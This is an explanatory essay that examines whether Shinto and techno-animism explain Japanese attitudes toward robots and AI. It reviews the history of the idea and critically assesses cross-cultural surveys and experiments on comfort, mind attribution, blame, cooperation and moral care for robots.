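# Cultural differences in intuitions about the moral status of robots and AI: the case of Japan

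## What is the claim about Japan and robots, and where did it come from?

Many writers on technology hold that people in Japan take to robots more readily than Europeans and North Americans do, and that Japanese religion is the reason. They usually argue that Shinto, a Japanese religious tradition centred on spirits and deities, leads people to find spirits in ordinary objects, and that this habit makes them comfortable with machines as companions. Some go further and suggest that Japanese culture already has room for robots among the beings that people can treat well or badly, which would make the claim relevant to ethics.

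*Why Westerners Fear Robots and the Japanese Do Not* (Ito, 2018) states the usual form of the claim. Joi Ito, then director of the MIT Media Lab, wrote the essay for Wired. He grew up on anime about people merging with machines, and he notes that the cartoon robot Astro Boy is a registered resident of Niiza, a city north of Tokyo. Ito credits the argument to a Japanese professor, whose name he has forgotten, at a meeting organised by the Honda Foundation in the late 1980s. According to the professor, Shinto does not set humans apart, and spirits live in rocks, tools, homes and even empty spaces, whereas Westerners find the idea of spirits in things childish or worse. The professor contrasted the Luddites, who smashed automated looms, with a picture of a Japanese factory robot that wore a cap, had a name and was treated as a colleague. Ito tentatively adds that societies that once held slaves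 on an industrial scale may fear revolt from whatever they put to work.

Ito then asks which rights, if any, robots deserve. His most striking example of concern for a robot is an odd one for his purpose because it involves an American. A military officer called off a test in which a legged robot was clearing mines because the officer thought the test was inhumane.

Commentators now apply the same explanation to AI. Allen (2026), in *Japan Doesn't Love AI As Much As You Think It Does*, reports that most theories about Japan's supposed love of AI involve Shinto. Allen, who lives in Tokyo, finds them faintly Orientalist, meaning that they treat an Asian society as exotic and look for deep explanations of everyday behaviour. People rarely cite the Puritans to explain why Americans like chatbots. Mikitani (2026), in *Japan’s AI optimism translates into AI-friendly policies*, instead attributes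 the optimism to the country's long history of working with machines. Mikitani runs the technology company Rakuten and has an interest in the optimism being real. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation's *AI Pessimism in Japan* (2026) draws on the same polling company as Mikitani but finds the public pessimistic.

### Terms

A being has moral status if its interests count morally for its own sake. Kicking a neighbour's dog wrongs the dog itself, whereas denting the neighbour's car wrongs only the neighbour. The dog is a moral patient, which means that others can wrong it. A moral agent is a being that can do wrong. Mind attribution means judging that something thinks, feels or is conscious, whether or not the judgement is correct.

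Animism is the belief that things, including objects, are alive or have a soul, or the habit of treating them that way. It overlaps with anthropomorphism, which is attributing human characteristics to nonhuman things, but an animist can believe in a waterfall spirit that doesn't resemble a person. Anthropocentrism, which Ito thinks is what is wrong with the West, is the view that humans stand above all else and that their good comes first.

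Followers of Shinto associate its spirits or deities, the kami, with places, natural forces, people and things. A common phrase refers to eight million kami. In *Shinto intelligence*, the Shinto priest Taishi Kato interprets the phrase less as a count of gods than as an admission that life and agency exceed human understanding. In Kato's view, a mountain remains sacred after geologists have explained it. He is writing about AI, which he describes as a mirror in which humanity meets itself, but he does not suggest that the software contains a kami.

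### From New Year ornaments to techno-animism

In *日本人とロボット* ("The Japanese and Robots"), the philosopher Kureha Makoto (呉羽真, 2021) traced the idea back as far as 1973, when the anthropologist Umesao Tadao gave the keynote lecture at an international congress of industrial designers in Kyoto. Umesao said that animism, which scholars had classed as primitive religion, was still alive in Japan. He argued that development and the growth of cities were destroying the plants and animals in which the gods used to dwell, so the gods had begun to live in buildings, machines and tools. As evidence, he cited the New Year customs of hanging sacred straw ornaments on cars and bicycles and setting out rice cakes for the telephone and the television.

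The customs are real, but they are weak evidence that people think objects have minds. A driver can hang an ornament on a car without believing that the car feels anything, and people who take their cars to a shrine at New Year go to pray that they won't have accidents.

A year after the lecture, the roboticist Masahiro Mori published *The Buddha in the Robot*. Mori is better known for the "uncanny valley", the hypothesis that robots that look almost human strike people as eerie. In the book he wrote that robots have buddha-nature, the potential to attain buddhahood. This idea is Buddhist and has little to do with kami, but Kureha, following the anthropologist Kubo Akinori, places Mori among the post-war engineers who drew on the picture of Japan as an animist country.

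The term "techno-animism" came from the anthropologist Okuno Takuji, who used it in the title of a 1983 essay and developed the idea in a 2002 book. Techno-animism is the idea that people, above all in Japan, extend animism to machines and so befriend them. Okuno argued that villagers in East Asia once talked with the animals, plants and insects around them, and that their descendants, having lost that world, have come to see living things in cars, mobile phones, computers and robots instead. He thought Christianity had taught people in Western Europe to rank humans above both animals and machines, and he attributed East Asia's different outlook to Buddhism.

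Yoshida Mitsukuni, a historian of science, attributed Japanese attitudes toward robots to Shinto. In *The Culture of Anima* (1985), which the carmaker Mazda published, he wrote that everything in the natural environment has a soul, and that tools made from natural materials therefore have one too. In his account, a tool's soul comes alive when the tool first works alongside a person. He cited factory workers who named their robots.

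Three works from 2006 brought the idea to international readers. Anne Allison's *Millennial Monsters*, a study of Japanese toys and popular culture, found an "animist unconscious" in the country's consumer goods. Allison was writing about capitalism as much as religion, and she did not offer a theory of how people treat robots. Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, did offer one. *Robot Companions*, by the anthropologist Fabio Gygi, quotes him as saying that the Japanese enjoy having robots around partly because of Shinto, since robots share in the sanctity of a world full of kami and are therefore natural partners for human beings. Geraci also records that many factories held consecration ceremonies for new robots in the early 1980s but stopped once robots were no longer a novelty.

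The third work, Naho Kitano's *‘Rinri’*, is the most informative about what a robot's "spirit" might be. Kitano, then at Waseda University in Tokyo, describes an old belief in spirits of the sun, mountains and trees that later spread to everyday utensils. In pre-modern Japan, owners often marked a tool with their name and the date of its first use, when it was believed to take on a spiritual existence. People still take worn-out tools to a temple or shrine for ritual burning. In December 2005, the robot company Tmsuk took its humanoid Kiyomori to the Munakata Taisha shrine to pray for robot safety and the success of the industry.

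But Kitano warns readers not to confuse this with the self-aware robots of Western science fiction. In her account, an object's spirit is tied to its owner, so a robot would gain one through years of close service to somebody. She connects this to *rinri*, the Japanese word for ethics, which she explains as the reasonable way to keep order and harmony in human relationships. A robot can become part of that order only through the person who uses it. If she is right, the belief gives a robot a place in someone's life, and perhaps a claim to proper handling, but not moral status in the sense above, since the robot does not yet count for its own sake.

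Later writers were less careful or had other aims. The anthropologist Jennifer Robertson wrote in 2010 that robots are living things within the Shinto universe. Casper Bruun Jensen and Anders Blok (2013) tried to use Shinto to rethink relations between humans and everything else, without saying what anybody in Japan believes. They wrote about a Shinto "cosmogram", a concrete model of the cosmos that a whole society can refer to. Gygi thinks this attempt fails, and that techno-animism remains a belief about other people's beliefs that "articulates what we think they think".

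Some Japanese roboticists do make this claim about their own culture, however, and Kureha collects examples. Asada Minoru wrote in 2010 that the Japanese sense a soul in desks and cups and so easily accept the idea of a robot with a mind. Ogawa Kohei, who designed an android that preaches at a Buddhist temple, told the BBC in 2020 that Japanese people can see a god in any object. Another engineer, Nakajima, repeated the point in 2018 while conceding that it had already been made over and over. In a Stanford master's thesis, Gray (2026) found that people in the field still often use Shinto and Buddhist ideas to explain their work. These remarks show that the explanation is popular among people who build robots. They are weaker evidence of what the public thinks, and roboticists have some reason to like an explanation that implies their customers are already well disposed toward robots.

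### What the argument can support

This material can support a respectable argument. In a tradition that draws no sharp line between persons and things, a spirit may live in a tree, an ancestor or a sewing needle. Someone raised in that tradition has no rule that excludes robots and no special reason to add one. Someone raised to believe that God made humans, and only humans, in his image does have a reason. Whatever a machine can do, it lacks the thing that gives humans their worth, and a machine in human shape may look like a trespass on God's work. The two populations could then differ even if hardly anyone in either thought about theology, because people in Japan would lack an objection that others have inherited.

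The argument's modesty is a strength. It predicts less resistance to robots in Japan, but not affection for them. It also doesn't imply that a robot can be a moral patient, because the lack of a reason to exclude robots from moral concern doesn't by itself justify including them.

Kureha finds three separate assertions in techno-animist writing:

- an observation, that Japanese people take an animistic and friendly attitude to artefacts which Westerners do not share;
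- an explanation, that the difference comes from traditional, and especially religious, views of nature and animals;
- an evaluation, that the Japanese attitude is better suited to the society that is coming, in which people will live among robots.

Kureha doubts all three, but allows that surveys give some support to the animistic part of the observation. Separating the three assertions is useful even if one disagrees with Kureha, because evidence for one is easily mistaken for evidence for the next. A poll in which Japanese respondents were fonder of robots would support part of the observation, but it wouldn't show that the explanation is right. People also cite other explanations, such as the mechanical dolls that entertained audiences in the Edo period (1603–1868) and comics like *Astro Boy*.

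The positive evaluation of techno-animism needs its own argument, and Kureha has trouble finding one. Okuno hoped techno-animism would help close a gap between humans and machines, under which he grouped war, terrorism, environmental damage and the control of individuals. But it is unclear how growing attached to weapons would prevent wars. A better argument is that animism makes it easier for workers to accept robots, as it supposedly did in Japanese factories in the 1980s. But Japanese firms at the time also offered lifetime employment, and workers have less reason to resent robots that cannot take their jobs.

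The claim about Japan has influenced debate in other countries. A set of British principles for robotics describes robots as simply tools, though very special ones. In *Robot Rights* (2018), the American philosopher David Gunkel objected that this seems right only from a Western point of view, and cited Japan as a counterexample.

Even the observation is vague, because writers disagree about who has the attitude and what a soul is. Writers who stress Shinto contrast Japan with the West, while Okuno, who stressed Buddhism, contrasted East Asia with Western Europe. By a soul, Umesao meant a god, while Okuno meant something closer to life and mind. A survey respondent who says that objects can have souls might mean any of these, and only a soul that can feel or want something would obviously give the object interests.

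Kureha's most useful point is that seeing a soul in a thing and being friendly to it are separate attitudes, which Okuno and others treat as one without comment. Someone who angrily hits a television because the picture is bad is treating it as a living thing, at least in behaviour, but is also being violent to it. Japanese folklore also has *tsukumogami*, tools that acquire a spirit after long use, and some of them curse people. Kureha also cites a study by Nomura Tatsuya and colleagues (2016) of children who abused a robot. The children saw the robot as humanlike rather than as a mere machine, but abused it anyway, out of curiosity, for fun or because someone told them to.

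Objecting to harm is a further step, since a person may think a robot has some sort of mind and still see nothing wrong in hitting it. Legal or social standing can be independent of all of these, as when the city of Niiza made Astro Boy, a cartoon character, a resident.

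## What do comparisons between countries find?

Kureha separates the observation that people in Japan take a friendly and animistic attitude to robots from any explanation of it. Surveys can test the observation. Japanese respondents say more often than Americans or Europeans that robots, or objects in general, have some kind of mind or soul. But they do not reliably like robots more, and in some surveys they like them less. There is less evidence about how people treat artificial agents, and the most striking result, from an economic game, is weaker than it first looks.

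Except for two surveys about chatbots, all the data come from before November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and talking to a machine started to become ordinary.

### Liking robots

*The influence of people's culture and prior experiences with Aibo* (Bartneck, Suzuki and colleagues, 2007) compared attitudes towards robots among people in China, Germany, Japan, Mexico, the Netherlands, the UK and the US. Aibo is Sony's robot dog. Respondents filled in the Negative Attitudes towards Robots Scale, which has 14 statements about interacting with robots, their influence on society, and emotions in dealing with them. Americans were the most positive and Mexicans the most negative. Japanese respondents worried about how robots might affect society, and particularly about the emotional side of dealing with them.

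MacDorman, Vasudevan and Ho (2008), in *Does Japan really have robot mania?*, point out that this line of research recruited people with special interests, such as members of online robot forums. The views of Germans on a robot forum, for example, are a poor guide to what Germans in general think.

Other comparisons usually use university students, who are easy to recruit and similar enough across countries to help the comparison, but too young and educated to represent the general population. Kureha summarises two such studies. In 2008, Nomura and colleagues found that Korean and American students had strong images of robots, both good and bad, while Japanese students had no strong image either way. In 2014, Haring and colleagues found that Japanese and European students were about equally positive about robots. Lim, Rooksby and Cross reviewed 50 studies in 2021 and concluded that people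 in Japan and Korea have more exposure to robots but view them less positively than people in countries such as the US, Australia and France.

Bartneck and colleagues suggested that Japanese respondents lack enthusiasm for robots because they see many of them and know their shortcomings. That is plausible, but it's not clear that Japanese respondents do see more robots. MacDorman and colleagues found that Japanese academics reported many more experiences with robots than American ones did. But in a 2022 comparison of online workers, the Japanese participants reported seeing robots in the media less often than the Americans did.

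### What people say and how fast they sort

Questionnaires record explicit attitudes, the ones people report, but people may not know their own attitudes or may prefer not to admit them. MacDorman and colleagues thought both problems were likely in Japan, where people collectively regard their country as robot-friendly and an unsure respondent can simply answer in line with that view.

They therefore added an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people sort pictures of robots and humans, mixed with pleasant and unpleasant words, using two keys. In one round, robots and unpleasant words share one key, while humans and pleasant words share the other. In a later round, the pairings switch. Someone who is faster in the first round presumably associates robots with unpleasant things more readily than humans.

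The participants were academics at one Japanese and one American university. On the questionnaire, the Japanese were warmer towards robots than the Americans were. On the implicit test, both groups had more pleasant associations with humans than with robots. Both also associated weapons more with robots than with humans, even though the Americans had reported that people were more threatening than robots.

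*A Cross-Cultural Comparison on Implicit and Explicit Attitudes Towards Artificial Agents* (Diana, Kawahara and colleagues, 2022) found much the same in two online experiments with 320 Dutch and Japanese participants. The Dutch were more negative about emotions in dealing with robots in the first experiment, and about interacting with robots in the second. The overall difference was small in the first experiment, and the average totals were almost identical in the second (36.3 for the Japanese and 36.1 for the Dutch). The implicit test showed a slight preference for humans over robots in both countries, with no significant difference between them. The analysis excluded 210 Japanese and 60 Dutch participants because their data were incomplete.

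Dutch participants who gave more negative answers about robots also tended to show a stronger implicit preference for humans, with correlations between 0.23 and 0.31, but among Japanese participants the correlations were close to zero. The Japanese participants may have reported the attitude they thought they should have, or they may have had one sort of robot in mind while answering and then seen pictures of another.

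Kureha suggests that Japanese society may put more pressure on people to be positive about robots. He also notes that academics are hardly typical and that psychologists dispute what the implicit test measures. The test also compares robots with humans, so it can't distinguish someone who dislikes robots from someone who likes them but likes people more. A null result doesn't show that the warmer answers were insincere.

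### Minds and souls

The part of the observation about animism has better support. Kureha cites two surveys. Yamagata (1999) asked school and university students in Japan, Britain and Ireland whether living and non-living things have life or a soul. Takahashi (2020) asked students in Japan and the US whether a soul can dwell in a thing. In both, Japanese students answered yes more often than students from the other countries. But neither question mentions robots, and a student who answered yes might have been thinking of something else, such as a doll.

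*Cross-Cultural Differences in Comfort with Humanlike Robots* (Castelo and Sarvary, 2022) reports three online experiments with American and Japanese crowdworkers. In the first, 250 Americans and 143 Japanese each saw a picture of one robot and rated how creeped out, uneasy and unnerved they would feel around it. The researchers reversed these ratings to get a comfort score from 0 to 10. Americans were much less comfortable with Nadine, an android with humanlike skin and hair, than with two simpler robots. Japanese participants were also less comfortable with Nadine, but the difference was not statistically significant.

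The second experiment, with 200 Americans and 193 Japanese, added a photograph of the woman Nadine was modelled on. Some participants read that she was human, and others read that she was a perfectly humanlike robot.

| Average comfort (0–10) | US | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 8.35 | 7.42 |
| Kuri, a simple robot | 6.77 | 6.97 |
| "Perfect" robot | 4.61 | 5.68 |
| Nadine | 3.34 | 5.19 |

This time human likeness significantly reduced comfort in Japan too, though the effect was about half as large as in the US. It is therefore too strong to say that humanlike robots make Americans uncomfortable but not Japanese people.

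The third experiment tested how robots' mental likeness to humans affects people's comfort with them. About 200 people in each country read about Pepper, a customer-service robot described as either able or unable to understand and express emotions. Americans were less comfortable with the emotional version (5.86 versus 6.78), while Japanese participants were more comfortable with it (5.64 versus 5.02). Participants also rated how far robots have a mind, a soul and consciousness on an 11-point scale from "not at all" to "completely". Average ratings were higher in Japan than in the United States for mind (2.97 versus 2.25), soul (2.93 versus 0.71) and consciousness (3.24 versus 1.38).

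These numbers support a weaker claim about Japan than the usual one. If the scale runs from 0 to 10, Japanese participants' average answers were well below the midpoint on all three questions. They doubted that a robot has a soul, though less strongly than Americans, who mostly rejected the idea.

The largest gap is on questions about the soul, where translation also matters most. Many Americans think of a soul as something that God gives to humans and that survives death, so to them a robot with a soul is close to a contradiction. A Japanese word for soul need not imply these beliefs. "Mind" is hard to translate for a different reason. The everyday word *kokoro* means both heart and mind, so a question that uses it covers feeling as well as thought. Researchers often check a translation by having a second person translate it back into the original language. This catches mistakes, but a word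 can translate back correctly and still mean something different to the people who read it.

Differences between countries may also reflect how people use rating scales. If people in one country avoid the ends of a scale, their averages will be closer to the middle whatever they believe. The comfort scores in the table look a little like this, since the Japanese were less comfortable than Americans with the human and more comfortable with Nadine. Avoiding extreme answers would also raise Japanese scores for souls, where the American average is close to zero. But it would not explain why emotions raised comfort in one country and lowered it in the other.

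Another comparison suggests that the difference in mind attribution is real. Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz (2021), in *Blaming the Reluctant Robot*, asked people in both countries to rate statements about robots from 1 to 10. On whether robots can feel fear, pain and joy, the Japanese average was 3.45 and the American average 2.17. On items about memory, intelligence and self-control, the averages were 7.28 and 5.96. Here the Japanese scores were further from the middle of the scale, whereas a habit of cautious answering would have pulled them toward it. The Japanese participants also pictured a machine-like robot more often, so their higher ratings did not come from imagining something more human.

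### Blame

Komatsu and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether people blame robots. Their participants read about a runaway train carrying four miners. Either a repairman or an advanced repair robot could save the four by taking an action that would kill another miner. Participants judged whether acting was permissible, then learned what the repairman or robot did and rated how much blame he or it deserved.

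People in both Japan and the US blamed the robot more than the human repairman for doing nothing. In the second experiment, which ran in both countries at the same time, blame for inaction averaged 23.7 for the robot and 14.3 for the repairman. When they acted, the robot and the repairman received almost equal blame. Japanese participants gave less blame overall, but the pattern was the same.

The countries differed in how many people refused to judge the robot, for example because it was "just a robot" or because its designers were responsible. In the second experiment, 18.7% of the Japanese and 25.1% of the Americans refused. The Japanese were students with an average age of 21, while the Americans were online workers with an average age of 37, so the gap may have little to do with culture. In the first experiment, which used Japanese crowdworkers, 16.3% refused, compared with 32% in earlier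 American studies. That makes age a less likely explanation, though the studies were done at different times.

Blame applies to moral agents, so results like these are not evidence about robots as moral patients. The ratings of fear, pain and joy are more relevant to moral patiency, but they did not predict who refused to judge the robot. People in Japan tend to attribute more mind to robots and to blame them more readily, but the first tendency does not seem to explain the second.

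### Cooperation and guilt

*Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) compares 600 people in Japan, who each played one of two economic games, with 604 Americans from an earlier study. People played for money, which makes their behaviour harder to fake than an opinion. The Japanese data are from June to August 2021.

In the Trust game, the first player can either end the game, which gives both players 30 points, or let the second player decide. The second player then chooses between 70 points each and 100 for themselves with nothing for the first player. Players exchange their points for real money. The second player knows that the first has cooperated, so the choice is whether to exploit that trust. In the other game, the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players choose at the same time. Each does better by defecting, but both do better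 if both cooperate than if both defect. Participants knew whether their partner was a human or an AI.

| Share who cooperated | With a human | With an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Trust game, second player, Japan | 66% | 56% |
| Trust game, second player, US | 75% | 34% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, Japan | 41% | 42% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, US | 49% | 36% |

The American drop from 75% to 34% is large, and the difference between the countries in the Trust game is statistically solid. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the researchers found no significant difference between the countries among players who expected their partner to cooperate. The study also does not establish its abstract's claim that exploitation of machines is absent in Japan. Japanese second players also cooperated less with the AI, by ten percentage points, and the researchers calculate that they had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of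 that size.

Afterwards, players rated their feelings from 0 to 6. Among those who had exploited a cooperative AI, average guilt was 2.5 in Japan and 0.7 in the US. American players felt guiltier about exploiting a human (1.5) than an AI, while Japanese players felt about equally guilty in both cases. Of these comparisons, this one comes closest to showing that people treat an artificial agent as something they can wrong. None of them included a direct question about whether it is acceptable to hurt a robot, which Ikari and others asked in their survey of moral care.

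But guilt may have other sources. Karpus and colleagues suggest that Japanese players may worry more about their reputation even with a machine, or may more readily imagine a human who benefits from the AI's winnings. The second idea would fit Kitano's account, in which an object matters through the person it belongs to. Karpus and colleagues also suggest that Japanese people may be more likely to see robots as moral patients, based partly on Komatsu and colleagues' finding about who accepts robots as targets of moral judgement. That finding supports the suggestion only weakly, because it is about robots as moral agents rather than moral patients.

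The instructions may also have contributed. The English text said that the AI "is being developed" to be sensitive to outcomes, such as by being aware of the points each side could earn. The Japanese text said more definitely that the AI is aware of the bonuses and understands that the result also depends on the player's choice. Its verb for "be sensitive to" is an everyday one for minding or caring about something. The Japanese text therefore described a somewhat more mindful partner. This difference is awkward for an experiment on whether people treat a machine like a person, though nobody knows how much it affected the results.

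By contrast, an earlier experiment with participants from Japan and the US suggests that Japanese participants also treated machines differently from humans. *Cooperation with autonomous machines through culture and emotion* (de Melo and Terada, 2019) reports that people readily sort humans into "us" and machines into "them", and cooperate less with machines as a result. Giving the machine a virtual face of a suitable ethnicity reduced this bias in both countries, so the Japanese participants must have had it to begin with.

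### Chatbots, and the comparison with China

Two surveys with 1,659 participants in all extend the question to chatbots and to a second East Asian country. The first compared 419 students of East Asian descent with 256 of European descent at a Canadian university. Both groups expected to enjoy talking to a friend more than talking to a chatbot, but the gap was much smaller among the East Asian students. The groups differed in anthropomorphism but not in animism, and anthropomorphism did not significantly account for the difference in expected enjoyment. Answers to a single item about whether the average robot is conscious did significantly account for it, but the researchers chose that item after seeing the data.

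The second survey covered 360 adults in the US, 310 in Japan and 314 in China. Japanese and Chinese participants again rated a conversation with a chatbot more favourably, relative to one with a friend or stranger, than Americans did. Participants also read an exchange between a person and either a chatbot or another human, after which the person reported feeling emotionally connected to the other party. Americans and Japanese approved less when the other party was a chatbot, by similar amounts, while the Chinese showed no significant difference. The Chinese participants also scored highest on anthropomorphism and animism, followed by the Japanese and then the Americans.

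On these measures, China differs from the US more than Japan does, which counts against the idea that Japan is special. Averaging China and Japan as "East Asia" would have hidden this. Okuno's contrast between East Asia and Western Europe fits the pattern better than a contrast based on Shinto, but social chatbots are also more common in China, and that alone might explain the pattern.

The researchers also tested whether anthropomorphism explains the differences between countries. They used a mediation analysis to check whether country predicts anthropomorphism and whether anthropomorphism predicts attitudes to chatbots, and to estimate how much of the gap between countries anthropomorphism explained. Anthropomorphism of technology accounted for part of the gap in expected enjoyment, even after they adjusted for animism and exposure to advanced technology. The Japanese and American participants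 reported similar exposure, so familiarity is unlikely to explain the difference between them.

The analysis can't establish whether people enjoyed chatbots first or saw them as human first, because the researchers measured everything at one time. People who enjoy chatbots may use them more and so come to see them as more human. A third factor, such as how the media in each country portray AI, could raise both. The analysis also can't show where the anthropomorphism came from, so it isn't evidence that the source was religion rather than comics or advertising.

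People in these surveys predicted how much they would enjoy talking to a chatbot but did not talk to one, and people are often wrong about what they will enjoy. The robot studies that rely on photographs and invented mining accidents have the same problem. Someone who is calm about a picture of the robot Nadine may feel differently when they see it turn its head.

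## Does animism explain why Japanese respondents object more to harming robots?

Animism probably does not account for the difference between Japanese and American respondents in the way most supporters of this explanation suggest. In a large survey of both countries, Japanese adults objected more than American adults to the mistreatment of robots, but they were no more animistic on the researchers' measure. Within Japan, however, more animistic respondents did object more, so the explanation is not entirely wrong.

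Ikari, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Religion-Related Values Differently Influence Moral Attitude for Robots*, surveyed 1,802 adults in the US and 1,979 in Japan. Participants saw pictures of three humanoid robots, then rated 13 short scenes from 1 (completely acceptable) to 7 (completely unacceptable). The scenes came from a standard set of stories about people who hurt or insult others, with a robot put in the victim's place. In one, someone keeps firing a pellet gun at a robot in the woods. In another, someone tells a robot it is too ugly to stand at the entrance. People who objected to some scenes usually objected to the rest, so the researchers combined the ratings into a single score for moral care for robots.

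The Japanese average was 0.54 standard deviations above the American one (d = 0.54). If scores are roughly normal, a random Japanese respondent scores above a random American about 65% of the time, even allowing for the wider spread of American scores, where 50% would mean no difference. Ikari and colleagues report standardised averages, which show how far apart the countries are but not whether the typical respondent in either found the scenes acceptable.

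A respondent can score high without seeing the robot as a moral patient. Someone may object to throwing a robot on the floor because it belongs to somebody else, or to yelling at one because yelling is rude. The survey had no matching questions about human victims, so it can't rule out that the Japanese respondents were stricter about bad behaviour of any kind. As a partial substitute, Ikari and colleagues adjusted their later analyses for self-reported empathic concern, which is associated with moral care for humans. But the Americans scored much higher on empathic concern (d = 0.67), which makes their lower care for robots harder to explain.

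### Animism

The usual account explains the gap only if people in Japan are more animistic and if animistic people care more about robots.

The researchers measured animism with statements such as "Sometimes I give a human name or pet name to objects around me". They combined the answers with those from an anthropomorphism questionnaire, which asks, for example, to what extent the ocean has consciousness. The two countries' averages on the combined scale were practically identical (d = −0.02). If both populations are equally animistic, a higher level of animism can't explain why Japanese respondents object more to harming robots.

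This is surprising, because Japanese respondents in earlier surveys were readier to say that objects can have souls. The choice of questions may be responsible. Ikari and colleagues had good reason to leave out a part of the animism scale about divinity in nature, which was so close to Shinto belief that the scale might have measured that instead. But if people in Japan are unusual in seeing divinity in nature, and not in naming their belongings, the remaining questions would miss the difference. The anthropomorphism questionnaire also asks about animals, so Americans who think that cheetahs have emotions get a higher "animism" score.

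The link between animism and moral care did differ between the two countries. It was estimated by regression, which shows how care varies with animism among people who are alike on the other things measured. In Japan, the coefficient was 0.19, meaning that people who scored one standard deviation higher on animism scored, on average, 0.19 standard deviations higher on moral care. In the US, it was slightly negative, at −0.07 in the paper's appendix and −0.06 in its main text.

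The bottom row of this table is for a person in each country who is one standard deviation above the national average for animism and average in other respects. It is calculated by combining the coefficients with the national averages. Zero in the table is the average for all participants.

| Animism, relative to own country | Moral care, Japan | Moral care, US | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation below average | 0.10 | −0.19 | 0.29 |
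| Average | 0.25 | −0.27 | 0.52 |
| One standard deviation above average | 0.40 | −0.35 | 0.75 |

The gap between Japanese and American respondents is widest among the most animistic people. But Japanese respondents with little animism still object to harming robots much more than Americans with little animism do, so something besides animism must contribute to the gap.

Surprisingly, more animistic respondents in the US cared less about robots. Part of the reason is that they also reported more contact with robots, and people with more contact cared less. Ikari and colleagues suggest that another reason is that Americans distinguish more sharply between humans and robots, and so find a robot that seems human disturbing.

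Spatola, Marchesi and Wykowska (2022), in *Different models of anthropomorphism across cultures and ontological limits in current frameworks*, offer some support for this idea. In their experiments, animism influenced how far people attributed thoughts, emotions and intentions to robots, but it did so differently in each group. Western participants relied more on how close to human they considered the robot, while East Asian participants relied more on a general tendency to explain its behaviour by mental states. An animistic American might see a robot as a poor imitation of a person, while an animistic Japanese person might simply see something with a mind. This is a guess, because they measured mind attribution and did not ask about harm. They also used statements about spirits living in the sea and mountains, which resemble the ones that Ikari and colleagues dropped.

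### Anthropocentrism

The modest version of the argument from religion holds that many Westerners have inherited a reason to exclude robots from moral concern that people in Japan lack. If this is right, the countries should differ in anthropocentrism but need not differ in animism, which is what Ikari and colleagues found. Americans agreed more than Japanese respondents with statements such as "Man is the most important species on earth" (d = 0.34), and Americans who agreed more strongly also cared less about robots (coefficient = −0.22). In Japan the link was much weaker (−0.06). The main text prints this coefficient as .06, but that is a misprint, because the text describes the link as negative and the appendix gives −.06.

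By the researchers' own figures, anthropocentrism explains only a small part of the difference between the countries, though they call it "the main driver." Multiplying the difference in anthropocentrism (0.34) by the American coefficient (0.22) gives about 0.07, so if Americans were no more anthropocentric than the Japanese, one would expect the gap to shrink from 0.54 to about 0.47. Using the Japanese coefficient gives an even smaller change.

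A more basic problem is that the regressions seem to use scores standardised separately within each country. That would explain why the coefficient for country is almost zero (−0.01) even though the raw averages are half a standard deviation apart. Such a regression compares people with others in their own country, so it can show which Americans care more about robots than other Americans do, but not why Americans on average care less than the Japanese.

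Even within each country, religion and the values associated with it explain little of the variation in moral care. All the variables together explained 29% of it in the US and 17% in Japan. Empathy and gender were among the strongest predictors, with empathic people and women objecting more in both countries. When the researchers replaced religious belief and attendance with animism and anthropocentrism, the share explained rose by only four percentage points in the US and three in Japan. Belief in the supernatural was associated with slightly less care in the US (−0.07) and slightly more in Japan (0.08). How often people visited shrines, temples or churches made no clear difference in either country.

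All of this evidence is correlational, so concern for robots might produce animism rather than the reverse. The American data give another reason for caution, because animism and anthropocentrism are positively correlated (0.22) when one would expect them to conflict. Perhaps few people hold either view as a worked-out philosophy, or some respondents tend to agree with any survey statement.

### Exposure to robots

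Familiarity with robots is the obvious alternative to animism. Yam, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Differences in People's Reactions and Applications of Robots*, review it alongside historical and religious explanations. They cite a 2006 study by Nomura and colleagues in which Japanese students who had seen real robots were less negative about them than students who had not. They also cite work in which German participants liked and trusted social robots less than Chinese and Korean participants, possibly because Germans encounter fewer of them. But they describe the evidence as mixed and say that most of their proposed mechanisms are untested.

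Exposure to robots is a poor explanation of moral care for them. In the survey by Ikari and colleagues, Japanese and American respondents reported almost the same amount of exposure (d = 0.01), and people with more exposure cared less about robots in both countries. Given that pattern, greater exposure in Japan would have predicted less care there.

The kind of exposure might still matter. Yam and colleagues contrast Astro Boy and Doraemon, a robot cat who helps a young boy out of trouble, with the killer machine of *The Terminator*. The survey measured how often people watched or read about robots, touched them, or built them, so someone who grew up on Doraemon could give the same answer as someone who grew up on *The Terminator*. Ikari and colleagues add that Japanese respondents may not have counted Doraemon as a robot, because he behaves so much like a person that viewers may forget he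 is one. Friendly stories could therefore explain part of the gap, as could the state's promotion of robots, but this survey did not test either explanation.

### Harmony with nature

The animist explanation also usually depends on the assumption that people in Japan once lived in harmony with nature and have extended this habit to machines. Kureha argues that this harmony is a modern myth.

The historian Hōjō Katsutaka, whom Kureha cites, writes that people in Japan have cut down forests since prehistoric times, and that treeless landscapes were common until the modern era. These landscapes were most widespread between the late sixteenth century and the Edo period. After the Second World War, foresters planted cedar on a huge scale while villages emptied, and people forgot what the countryside used to look like. The historian Conrad Totman describes two deforestation crises before industrialisation.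 In his account, forests survived the later one because the government and villages restricted logging and planted trees, for practical reasons that had little to do with love of nature.

The religion scholar Nakamura Ikuo found that whaling communities held memorial rites for whales out of awe and fear, though people also cite the rites as a sign of fellowship with animals. Modern attitudes don't fit the idea of fellowship well either. In a 2015 comparison by Oyamada and colleagues, the Japanese, like the Americans, tended to see nature as scenery, whereas Koreans tended to see it as a partner to live with.

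Folklore about *tsukumogami*, tools that gain spirits, goes back at least to the Muromachi period (roughly the fourteenth to sixteenth centuries). People in Japan were therefore imagining souls in manufactured things long before there were robots, which supports the claim that the tradition is old. But the spirits in these stories are vengeful, which conflicts with the techno-animist idea of harmony. Kureha suspects that techno-animist writers overlooked the stories because they were so attached to that idea.

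Kureha gives strong evidence against a Japanese tradition of kindness to nature, but weaker evidence against a tradition of animism. The evidence may even be compatible with moral concern. Someone who holds a rite to calm a whale's spirit seems to think the whale has a grievance, which is closer to treating it as a moral patient than liking whales would be. A fearful animist could also give high ratings in the survey, though perhaps out of prudence rather than for the robot's sake.

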